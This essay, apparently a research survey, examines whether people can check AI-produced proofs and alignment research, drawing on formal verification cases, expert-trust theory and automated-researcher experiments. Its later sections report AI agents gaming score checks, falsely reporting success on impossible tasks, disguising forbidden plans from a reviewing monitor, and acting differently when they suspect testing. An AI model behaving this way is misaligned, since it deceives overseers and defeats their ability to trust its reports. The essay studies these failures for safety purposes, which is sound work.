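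For very long proofs, even running the check takes some effort. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the mathematician behind the Xena blog to look at the 13 million lines of code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), his computer ran out of memory, and he could run the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

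A person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will never accept a proof of it.

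A mistake that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous. If someone's code required n to be at least 3 and also at most 2, no number would qualify, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof. A completed proof therefore shows that the formal statement is true, but not that it is as strong as people intended.

Xena's example of a statement that is hard to check is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom has proved it in Lean. Just stating it takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would usually leave a real group off the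 list and make the claim false.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems from October 2026 that came with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw that there were Lean files but did not read them could easily have assumed it did.

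A formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a written argument into Lean can change its meaning until Lean accepts the code. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true. But someone who reads the written proof to learn why it is true may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

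They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every text written in ordinary mathematical language. A mathematician can still read two lines about Fermat's theorem and notice the zeros.

Formal checking also finds mistakes that human readers missed. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 126,367 lines of Lean to prove a theorem behind a well-known result in quantum computing. In the process, they corrected several conditions and error bounds in the published proof. They also had to guard against what they call statement drift, in which the formal statement gradually moves away from the original.

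The day after the Riemann proof came out, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The complaint about understanding is fair. But ordinary proofs don't meet the standard of full certainty either, as the corrections by Lu and colleagues show.

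The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a more moderate view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority and says he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself. Plato makes a similar distinction near the end of *Meno*, where Socrates says that true beliefs are as useful as knowledge, but that people tend to lose them unless they work out the reasons. A well-supported true belief is enough for someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem.

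### The Yang–Mills committee

Five physicists and mathematicians faced the problem of the formal statement in autumn 2026. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts that Yang and Mills wrote down their type of theory in 1954. Physicists use it to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October OpenAI announced that its AI had proved this for the theory without matter. The proof is half of a prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, is still open.

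None of the five had found the proof, but they were well placed to say what it had to show. Arthur Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize problem, and David Gross had shared a Nobel Prize for working out how such theories behave at very short distances. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that they planned to release the Lean version first and the 1,147 written pages later.

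Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* at the start of November that they were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones. By 25 November they had finished these checks on the first submission. In their fourth statement, they explained that a computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but that people have the harder job of making sure it proves what OpenAI said it had proved.

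The committee found that OpenAI's own formal test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A test can be too weak if, for example, it requires only the general axioms for quantum theories of this kind, because a theory of particles that never affect one another can also satisfy those axioms. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

These five people took about a month to recognise a solution they hadn't found. A committee that knew less physics would probably have accepted the first test, so they needed expertise to recognise the solution, though not a proof of their own. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on, which no proof checker would have revealed.

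Other physicists had already recommended something similar. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) advises physicists to question whether the formal statement of a machine-made proof matches the physical claim, and to examine enough of the key steps to understand how the proof works.

### Does the gap extend to research?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), thinks evaluating work is easier than producing it in many other fields too. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and that people can choose a phone they couldn't build. He believes the same is true of academic research, including AI alignment research.

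Wentworth disagrees. He thinks people get the impression that checking is easier than solving from problems like factoring, which computer scientists have grouped together precisely because their solutions are easy to check. That checking is easier for these problems is a much weaker claim than that it is easier in general. His counterexample is the problem of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone who can program can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

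Critics objected that this compares writing one program with judging all of them. A client who wants a program that halts can reject any that doesn't obviously halt. In one critic's example, a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is too close to six inches to measure easily, the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, many websites accept only a simpler format from their users instead of raw web code, because harmful code is hard to spot.

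Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when someone may be trying to fool the checker. An honest contractor delivers a program that clearly halts, while a dishonest one can look for a program that seems to run forever but eventually halts, or one that seems to halt but runs forever. The client therefore has to be prepared for any program.

The critics answer that a client can get help. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw that someone points out. Leike therefore wants one AI to write the program and another to look for bugs, so that people only have to judge the bugs the second one reports. If the report is too complicated to judge, a further AI assistant can look for mistakes in it.

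Mathematicians have recently tried this with written proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer called OSVerify, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints without a formal proof checker. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, that experts confirmed them, and that the main conclusions still held. So the experts could recognise the mistakes once OSVerify had pointed them out, as Leike would expect.

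The same source also shows that a clean review may be weak evidence that a proof is correct. OSVerify found a major error in a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had reviewed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. Confirming a reported flaw is much easier than establishing that none remain, which is what anyone relying on a proof needs to know.

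Wentworth also doubts that people can always confirm a flaw when they see it. He cites juries, which he considers very unreliable even though each side's lawyer points out the other's mistakes. Another participant thought juries probably go wrong for other reasons. Wentworth's better argument is that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they couldn't confirm, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

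Leike describes an experiment that partly avoids this problem. Researchers take an answer to a real question, plant a subtle flaw in it, and show each person either the original or the altered version. Because they know where the flaw is, they can measure how often people find it, with and without help from an AI. In an early trial with text summaries, people found more flaws when they could read an AI's criticisms. An audience member pointed out that an evaluator might learn to detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out.

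He also argues that research must be easier to judge than to produce, because otherwise nobody with a good idea could convince anyone else, and everyone would have to come up with it independently. This shows that researchers can persuade one another, but they have sometimes done so with ideas that were false.

Another example from these discussions is a business owner who hires a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the business needs. The owner can confirm that the price and dates are right, but may not notice that the contract lacks a clause about who pays if a supplier goes bankrupt. The person who gave the example expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to get a much better contract, which is probably true. Still, if a second lawyer asked what would happen if a supplier went bankrupt, an owner without that expertise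 could see that the question mattered.

### Choosing between experts

The owner may then have two lawyers who disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered this situation in a 2001 paper on how a novice can decide which expert to trust. He identified five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- whether other experts agree with them;
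- what people who assess experts think of them, including through degrees and other credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

A novice often can't judge experts' arguments directly, because they rest on claims that only experts can assess. But a novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps repeating the same point. At Leike's talk, a listener said he often hears physicists talk about quantum gravity but doesn't really understand them, and has learned to get two of them to argue with each other. Goldman recognised that the better debater may still be wrong. Language models can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, so arguing well is probably weaker evidence that a model is right than that a physicist is.

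Goldman shows that agreement among experts is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the experts are independent. Suppose a novice gives an expert's claim a 50% chance of being true, and a second expert would agree 80% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false. When the second expert agrees, the chance rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. If the second expert is a disciple who would agree in either case, the chance stays at 50%, even if a hundred such disciples agree. Three clean reviews from ChatGPT and Codex may likewise have been weak evidence, because OpenAI makes both and they probably overlook many of the same things.

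People can sometimes judge an expert's track record even when they can't judge the current claim, because some expert claims can be checked later by anyone. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse. A novice can't evaluate the calculation that predicts one many years ahead, but anyone in the right place on the right day can see whether it happens. If an astronomer has predicted several eclipses correctly, people who know no astronomy therefore have good reason to believe the next prediction.

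### Four kinds of check

How well people can recognise an answer depends largely on the best check they have for it:

| Check | Examples | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | The factors of 8051; a formal proof | The calculation may answer a different question from the one people meant |
| By outcome | A chess game; a predicted eclipse; a drug trial | The outcome may come too late, or have another cause |
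| By expert reading | A written proof; the match between a formal theorem and a physical theory | Experts may overlook a mistake or share a false assumption |
| None agreed | The definition of virtue; whether a housing policy is just | People may take a persuasive answer for a correct one |

The order has little to do with how hard the problem is to solve. Chess is hard to play well, but as Leike notes, people can see who won without understanding the winner's strategy.

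Some problems need more than one kind of check. In the Yang–Mills case, a computer checked the proof and experts checked the statement. Economic policy has outcomes, such as the unemployment rate, but nobody can see what would have happened under a different policy. People also disagree about what economic policy should achieve. Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which policies are good.

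New evidence can also make a solution easier to check. When Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952, other scholars could only judge whether his argument was convincing. Archaeologists then applied his sound values to a newly excavated tablet that had pictures of pots beside the words. The words described tripods, and jars with four handles, three handles or none, and the pictures matched. Scholars could now judge the decipherment largely by its results instead of by his argument alone. A similar find in Pakistan or India could let people check a proposed decipherment of the Indus script, even if no person had deciphered it first.

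### Philosophy

Philosophy may be the hardest case. Wei Dai, a programmer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, describes philosophy as what people do when they face confusing questions and have no established method for answering them. A proof can end an argument in mathematics, but a philosophical argument tends to prompt a counterargument, and no fixed number of rounds is sure to settle the matter.

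Dai compares this to a machine that can keep revising its answer. It may eventually reach the right answer and stop revising, but it never signals that it has finished, so an observer can't tell whether the current answer is final. Similarly, people may already have the right answer to some philosophical question without being able to know that it is right.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares philosophy with drawing hands. Early image generators often drew hands with four or six fingers, but they have since become much better. People can easily recognise a bad hand even if they can't define a good one, and developers could always take more photographs of hands. Philosophy has many of the features that made hands difficult, such as a shortage of good examples in the training data. But people can't quickly produce more good philosophy or easily tell whether a model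 is getting better at it.

One reader replied that philosophers don't agree on what good philosophy is. If a model wrote like Jacques Derrida, many philosophers in English-speaking countries would call it bad philosophy, while Derrida's followers might say those critics don't write philosophy at all. Dai hoped that a better understanding of what each tradition is doing would help people decide, but he admitted this was only a partial plan.

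Philosophy does have some checks, though. For a long time, many philosophers accepted that knowledge is true belief with a good justification, an idea that goes back to Plato. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. In a similar one, someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, and so has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it. Most people would say this person doesn't know the time. People had missed such cases for centuries, but can usually see the problem within a minute of hearing one.

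If an AI produced new counterexamples, people could recognise them as good philosophy. But a counterexample only shows that a theory is wrong, and philosophers have no comparable test to show that one is right. They have proposed many replacements for the old definition without agreeing on one.

In the discussion of Dai's ideas, one participant objected that people would already need to know a great deal about a hard philosophical problem to believe that some computation would solve it. This objection is close to the five-step argument. Dai answered that a general class of problems may be easier to understand than one of its members. For example, someone with a good theory of decision-making can build a machine that handles a complicated decision without working out the decision first.

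Another participant suggested building a series of models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them if they kept agreeing with one another and with human reasoning that the developers had held back for testing. Dai thought this was riskier than understanding philosophy properly, because the models might fail on an entire class of philosophical problems, and nobody would test for this if nobody knew the class existed. Almost nobody trusted the models of the time to do philosophy, but he also worried that more people would trust a model that had become more convincing without getting better at it, and that it could be hard to persuade them they were wrong.

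## Whether success on checkable questions justifies trust on uncheckable ones

Goldman's astronomer earns a novice's trust by predicting eclipses that anyone can see. This record is a good reason to trust the astronomer about the next eclipse, a weaker reason on the origin of the universe, and hardly any reason on whether euthanasia is wrong. AI models now have an impressive record in mathematics. That record justifies trusting them on questions nobody can check only to the extent that good performance carries over from one kind of question to another.

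People have debated this question mostly in the context of alignment research, because AI companies intend to have models do much of it. For example, it is easy to check whether a new training method makes a model lie less often on a standard test, but much harder to check whether the test would expose a more intelligent liar. Wentworth doubted that people could successfully delegate such work without being able to judge it. His opponents hope to find reasons to trust an AI researcher even when they can't judge its work.

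### Judging the work and judging the worker

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it and try to follow the physics, or find out who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Most people do some of both. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem able to invent it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

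For AI, evaluating the process largely means finding out how a model generalises from tasks people judge well to tasks they judge badly. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about how it would do on level 3. They can also look inside the model for signs of its goals. A deceptive model could do well on level 2 in order to be trusted on level 3, so Carlsmith considers detecting such models especially important.

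Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. In a science like biology, researchers make fuzzier judgements about what an experiment means, but further experiments keep correcting them. In philosophy and futurism, neither a number nor an experiment can settle most disputes, and he thinks people have a much poorer record there. Alignment research includes all three kinds. He would automate the experimental part first, then use the extra labour to study how models generalise and to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

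Companies that want AI to design drugs or business strategies face similar difficulties, so Carlsmith expects a lot of money to go into solving them. He warns that this is only partly reassuring, because a company can try again if a mistake spoils its attempt to build a more capable model, but there may be no second chance for anyone if it relies on a mistaken argument that a dangerous model is safe.

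In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who has since moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, sets his team the limited goal of building a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. The model can then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence, so the team doesn't have to do that directly. Leike expects to understand what such a model is doing because it would be working at a human level in his own field.

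Leike also reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success, and made little progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help people follow a model's reasoning don't help with them. Leike thinks this need not stop automated research, because many parts of the field have measurable goals, and where judgement is weak, models could try a great many ideas and replicate the most interesting results several times.

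### Rewarding good reasoning

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, Joshua Clymer responds to the worry that an AI trained on people's judgements will only reproduce their mistakes. He proposes training AI agents to reach better conclusions than their trainers by rewarding them for how they form beliefs. Graders would check whether an agent changed its mind appropriately when it found new evidence and noticed the important uncertainties.

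The graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. If they graded answers on whether guns should be legal, they would tend to reward an agent for agreeing with them. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways, have them research and debate an important question, such as whether to release a new model, and combine their answers.

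Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who brush the ice to guide a stone that is already sliding. The graders wouldn't need to know the right answer, as long as they could recognise when an agent was improving its beliefs.

Choosing questions on which graders have no opinion avoids the requirement that people solve the problem first, and it reduces the error that comes from graders wanting to be agreed with. But a grader who has no opinion about student loans probably doesn't know much about them either, and so may miss a bad argument.

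Clymer therefore wants developers to test the result. They could withhold everything written after 2020 from an agent's training, then see whether it forecasts later events better than people did and whether it makes the main discoveries of the following years. People know the answers and the agent can't have read them, so this would be a good test of whether the agent can do new research. But the list of discoveries would include only those that people came to accept, so an agent could do well on it and still be unreliable on questions where people never recognised the right answer.

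Clymer accepts that the method fails if agents start out seriously misaligned, for example because they care about winning approval. They would also have to stay honest as their work became harder to follow, perhaps by monitoring one another. A critic replied that most agents would be somewhere between honest and scheming, with goals that depend on their surroundings, and that a group of them would not reliably correct itself. Clymer answered that people have such faults too, and that humanity would probably still solve alignment given a very long time. The critic disagreed, arguing that many groups of people given that task would eventually drift to something else.

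Another critic pointed out that an agent may be able to tell whether people know how to grade the question it is working on. Hiding this from the agent might require withholding so much knowledge that it would be of little use as a researcher.

Clymer thinks developers should defer to AI agents that reason as well as the best people and report their findings as honestly, because the alternative is to rely on people. This standard is fair but demanding. Another participant in the discussion noted that an AI can speed up research without deserving that kind of deference. Someone who hires a fast programmer can still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

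### From easy problems to hard ones

Carlsmith's physics example assumes that ability on easier problems is evidence of ability on harder ones. Researchers have tested this assumption on problems whose answers they already knew. In an early test, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They trained an evaluator on levels 1 to 3 to judge whether the steps of a solution were correct, then had it score attempts at problems from levels 4 and 5.

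One use of these scores was weighted voting. Suppose a model attempts a problem three times and gets 12, 12 and 15. In an ordinary vote, 12 wins. If the evaluator scores the attempts 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, then 15 wins by 0.9 to 0.5. Sun and colleagues found that the evaluator's advantage over ordinary voting was greater on the harder problems. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on a test covering all five levels.

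The evaluator also served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The best model with 7 billion parameters reached 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. Most of the improvement came on the easier problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On levels 4 and 5 it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems. These scores are now outdated, but the experiment showed that an evaluator can be useful on problems harder than any it was trained on.

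Later results are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that nearly every training method tested improved performance on hard cases even when the training cases were easy, but that transferring a procedure to a different form of the same task was more difficult. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. It found that transfer between levels was limited and shrank as the gap between them grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), by contrast, models trained on hard problems could still do easy ones, but models trained on easy problems didn't improve much on hard ones.

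So success from level 1 to level 2 is modest evidence about level 3, and poor evidence about level 10. All these experiments also keep the kind of question fixed. A level 5 problem is harder than a level 3 problem, but a correct answer to either is correct for the same sort of reason. None of the experiments tests what happens when the standard for a good answer changes too, as when a model trained on mathematics is asked whether a safety argument is convincing.

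### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have made the most detailed case against relying on carry-over. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, imagine a company that uses each generation of AI to help decide whether the next is safe. They assume that the AIs are not deliberately sabotaging the work, and argue that the company could still become confident in a dangerous model:

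1. Deciding whether a model is safe involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
2. Training on that judgement produces AIs that make mistakes people don't notice.
3. The pieces of evidence share assumptions, so together they prove less than they seem to.
4. Success on easier tasks can't show that an AI does these tasks well, because nobody can reliably grade it on them.

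People can usually recognise good writing, so models' success at writing doesn't show that they will do well on fuzzy tasks where human feedback is misleading. For example, nearly all nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, so a panel of leading physicists in 1880 would have marked this wrong answer as correct. Physics recovered because experiments kept exposing mistakes, and physicists gave up the aether after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905.

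Suppose people train a model on their own reviews of its work. The work contains 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and the reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes but only 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 74 and miss 26. If training removes everything they found, and the next model makes only the other 26 mistakes, the same reviewers will find 9 of them and miss 17. The number they find has dropped by 88%, but the number they miss has dropped by only about a third. The work has improved, but much less than the reviewers would think.

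Bowkis and colleagues fear that the outcome could be worse than this, because AIs also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested, and a human reviewer might not think to check for that. Reviewers would also have far more work to read, and some of the arguments might use concepts they can't understand.

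On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts, according to figures from early 2026. People could catch these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. If the papers were independent, together they would be strong evidence. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong, even if every experiment was done carefully.

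Leike suggests that models replicate the most interesting results. A reader of his essay objected that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. The reader added that fuzzy judgements occur throughout research, even in writing code, where a programmer decides what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. There are too many of these judgements for people to check each one separately.

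Suppose people want an AI to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. They can't easily grade such designs, so they train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can grade those predictions. This seems likely to help, since accurate predictions require some understanding of why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the AI could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. People would have to grade the designs to find out whether the skill had carried over.

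Drug researchers face a similar problem, but they know roughly how well results in mice predict results in humans because they have gone on to test many of the same drugs in humans. No such follow-up is possible for a question that nobody can ever grade.

The argument shows that people would need indirect evidence that skills carry over. It doesn't show that skills fail to carry over, and Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that it does. They suggest using tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for everyone else, so experts can check whether an AI helped non-experts reach the right answer. They also suggest having models work on research problems that people solved after the models' training data ends, much as Clymer does. If skills carried over reliably in many such cases, it would be reasonable to expect the same in some cases that nobody can grade, but less so if those cases were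 also much harder or involved unfamiliar ideas.

### When the only direct test is dangerous

People can observe the answers to some questions only by taking an unacceptable risk. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin describes this as a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but the cells may respond differently from a patient.

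Griffin thinks people who want to make AI more capable have better choices. To train an AI to make money, they could reward it for the value of a pretend investment account, then a real one, then a whole company. Each test measures the AI's ability to make money more directly and is more expensive to fail, but even a reckless company could probably survive several failures. Similarly, people may be unable to tell in advance whether an idea for improving AI is good, but they can eventually see whether the models built with it score better.

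For alignment, the most direct test would be to release a superintelligence and see whether it turns against people. If it did, nobody could use the result to improve the next one. One safer substitute is to ask human evaluators whether alignment research looks good, but rewarding research for looking good has the problems Bowkis and colleagues describe.

One reader of Griffin's note compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists had to work out whether a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The army officers in charge couldn't check the calculation and had to trust the physicists. They had some grounds for that trust, because other physicists could check the calculation and the physics behind it had passed many harmless tests. People would have much less reason to trust an argument that a superintelligence is safe if that argument relied on a new theory of how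 such minds behave.

Griffin expects the outcome to depend partly on whether AI improves gradually. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers should be able to learn a good deal about the next model from safe tests on the current one, but they may learn very little if there is a sudden jump.

### What automated researchers have done

Anthropic has tested how well AI agents do alignment research when there is a score to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem Burns and colleagues had studied, which is how to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The two models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was again the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered.

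Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. The researchers had expected several of the agents' successful ideas to fail, but they could still understand those ideas, in much less time than they would have needed to come up with them.

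The score of 0.97 probably overstates what the agents achieved. They never saw the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

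Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the ideas on other tasks, judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse there. When they tried one of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

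The agents also found a shortcut in the mathematics task. If several solutions to a problem reached the same answer, that answer was often correct, so an agent could do well without learning anything from the weak teacher. Shortcuts like this also worked on separate test problems, so success on new cases is not always evidence that a method does what people wanted.

A second experiment dealt with behaviour that people want to prevent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents work on one of ten failures at a time, such as deception, flattery or giving in to harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked for up to 48 hours. They tested training methods on small models, which they trained for about half an hour per attempt.

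Every failure had three to five tests that the agents could try to improve on. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. To keep agents from doing well by exploiting a single test, Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two tests but none of it on a third would get no credit, although its ordinary average would be 33%.

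For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that this was not a direct contest. The agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts and keep the best, while the people had to propose a method without seeing any results. In separate runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

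The results carried over to several cases the agents hadn't worked on. For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually helped in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another judges the response. When agents had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't carry over, so the variety of tests seems to matter.

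The hidden test was less familiar for some failures than for others. For power-seeking, it used different games from a collection the agents had already worked with. For prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, it moved from text tasks to an agent using tools. The prompt injection test is a much better test of whether success carries over, though its results could still be measured.

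Even here, the check for lost abilities missed a decline. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. All ten passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The scores showed the decline, but a company that looked only at whether a model had passed would have missed it.

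The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. Eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitor that confirmed the cheating, so the figure includes only cheating that the model could recognise in the work of its own copies.

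In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples to raise the early version's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for Leike's plan, since a weaker model improved a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so the result doesn't show how the improved model would behave in situations that Petri doesn't test.

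Together the two experiments are strong evidence that AI can do useful alignment research. They also provide evidence that the results carry over to new data, somewhat larger models and related tests. They don't test whether the same agents could decide which failures to test for, or judge whether a model with good scores is safe to release. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to the kind of open-ended work Bowkis and colleagues discuss. They chose these ten failures partly because tests for them already existed, and note that agents have nothing to improve on when a failure is new or very rare. As one remedy, they suggest training a model to predict each new generation's failures from those of earlier generations, which are already known.

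### Whether trust can replace checking

One contributor to the debate argued in 2026 that handing a task to an AI requires trust more than the ability to check its work. The contributor distinguished testing a model for misalignment from deciding what counts as misalignment. An AI can do the testing fairly safely, since people can compare its results with a standard. But people have nothing similar to compare the standard itself with, so they will have to trust whoever sets it.

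Scientists already depend on one another for results they haven't checked. Hardly anyone who uses a result from a particle accelerator could repeat the experiment. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists can trust such results because they can hold one another responsible, and that people can rely on an AI but not trust it, because it can't be responsible for anything. According to the 2026 argument, trust is necessary but doesn't require responsibility. On this view, an AI would deserve trust if it could handle cases that its rules don't settle, did so in a stable and predictable way, and made mistakes that people could find and correct.

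These are sensible conditions, but people would have to check whether an AI met them. The last is especially difficult to check, because people can't find a mistake they can't recognise. Another obstacle, already noted in the argument, is that a model may suspect it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. If a model behaves differently when it thinks people are watching, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of what it will do later.

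*Automation collapse* makes a similar argument against plans to let AI design safe systems and then test the results. To trust the results as much as a method they understood, people must either work out afterwards what the AI did and why it is safe, or have good reason to believe that the whole arrangement of AIs and tests is safe. But anyone with such a reason already knows how to build a capable and safe AI, which was the original problem.

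This objection is strong if people want to be nearly certain, but weaker if they have to choose between imperfect options, as Clymer and Leike assume. A patient who can't judge surgeons' technique may still be right to choose the surgeon with the better record. As with Goldman's astronomer, though, the record is useful only because people could see the earlier outcomes.

### Questions with no outcome to wait for

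In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith contrasts philosophical questions with forecasts, which people can't check today but can eventually compare with events. Forecasters can also practise on older questions whose outcomes are already known. Philosophical questions don't have such outcomes. In ethics, people can find out how opinions have changed and where they agree, but this doesn't tell them whether the agreed view is right.

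Carlsmith distinguishes being able to do philosophy well from being disposed to do it. He expects advanced AIs to be capable of it eventually, and worries more about whether they will reason in ways that people would accept on reflection. Success on checkable questions is mostly evidence about ability. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would show that a model can reason extremely well, but it would be little evidence of how the model will treat people when nobody can follow what it is doing.

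His main example is manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is wrong, but they are less sure about emotional rhetoric. An AI that could predict exactly how someone would react to each possible wording would face many new cases. It couldn't always ask the person what was acceptable, because if it knew that one wording of the question would get a yes and another a no, choosing how to ask might already be manipulative.

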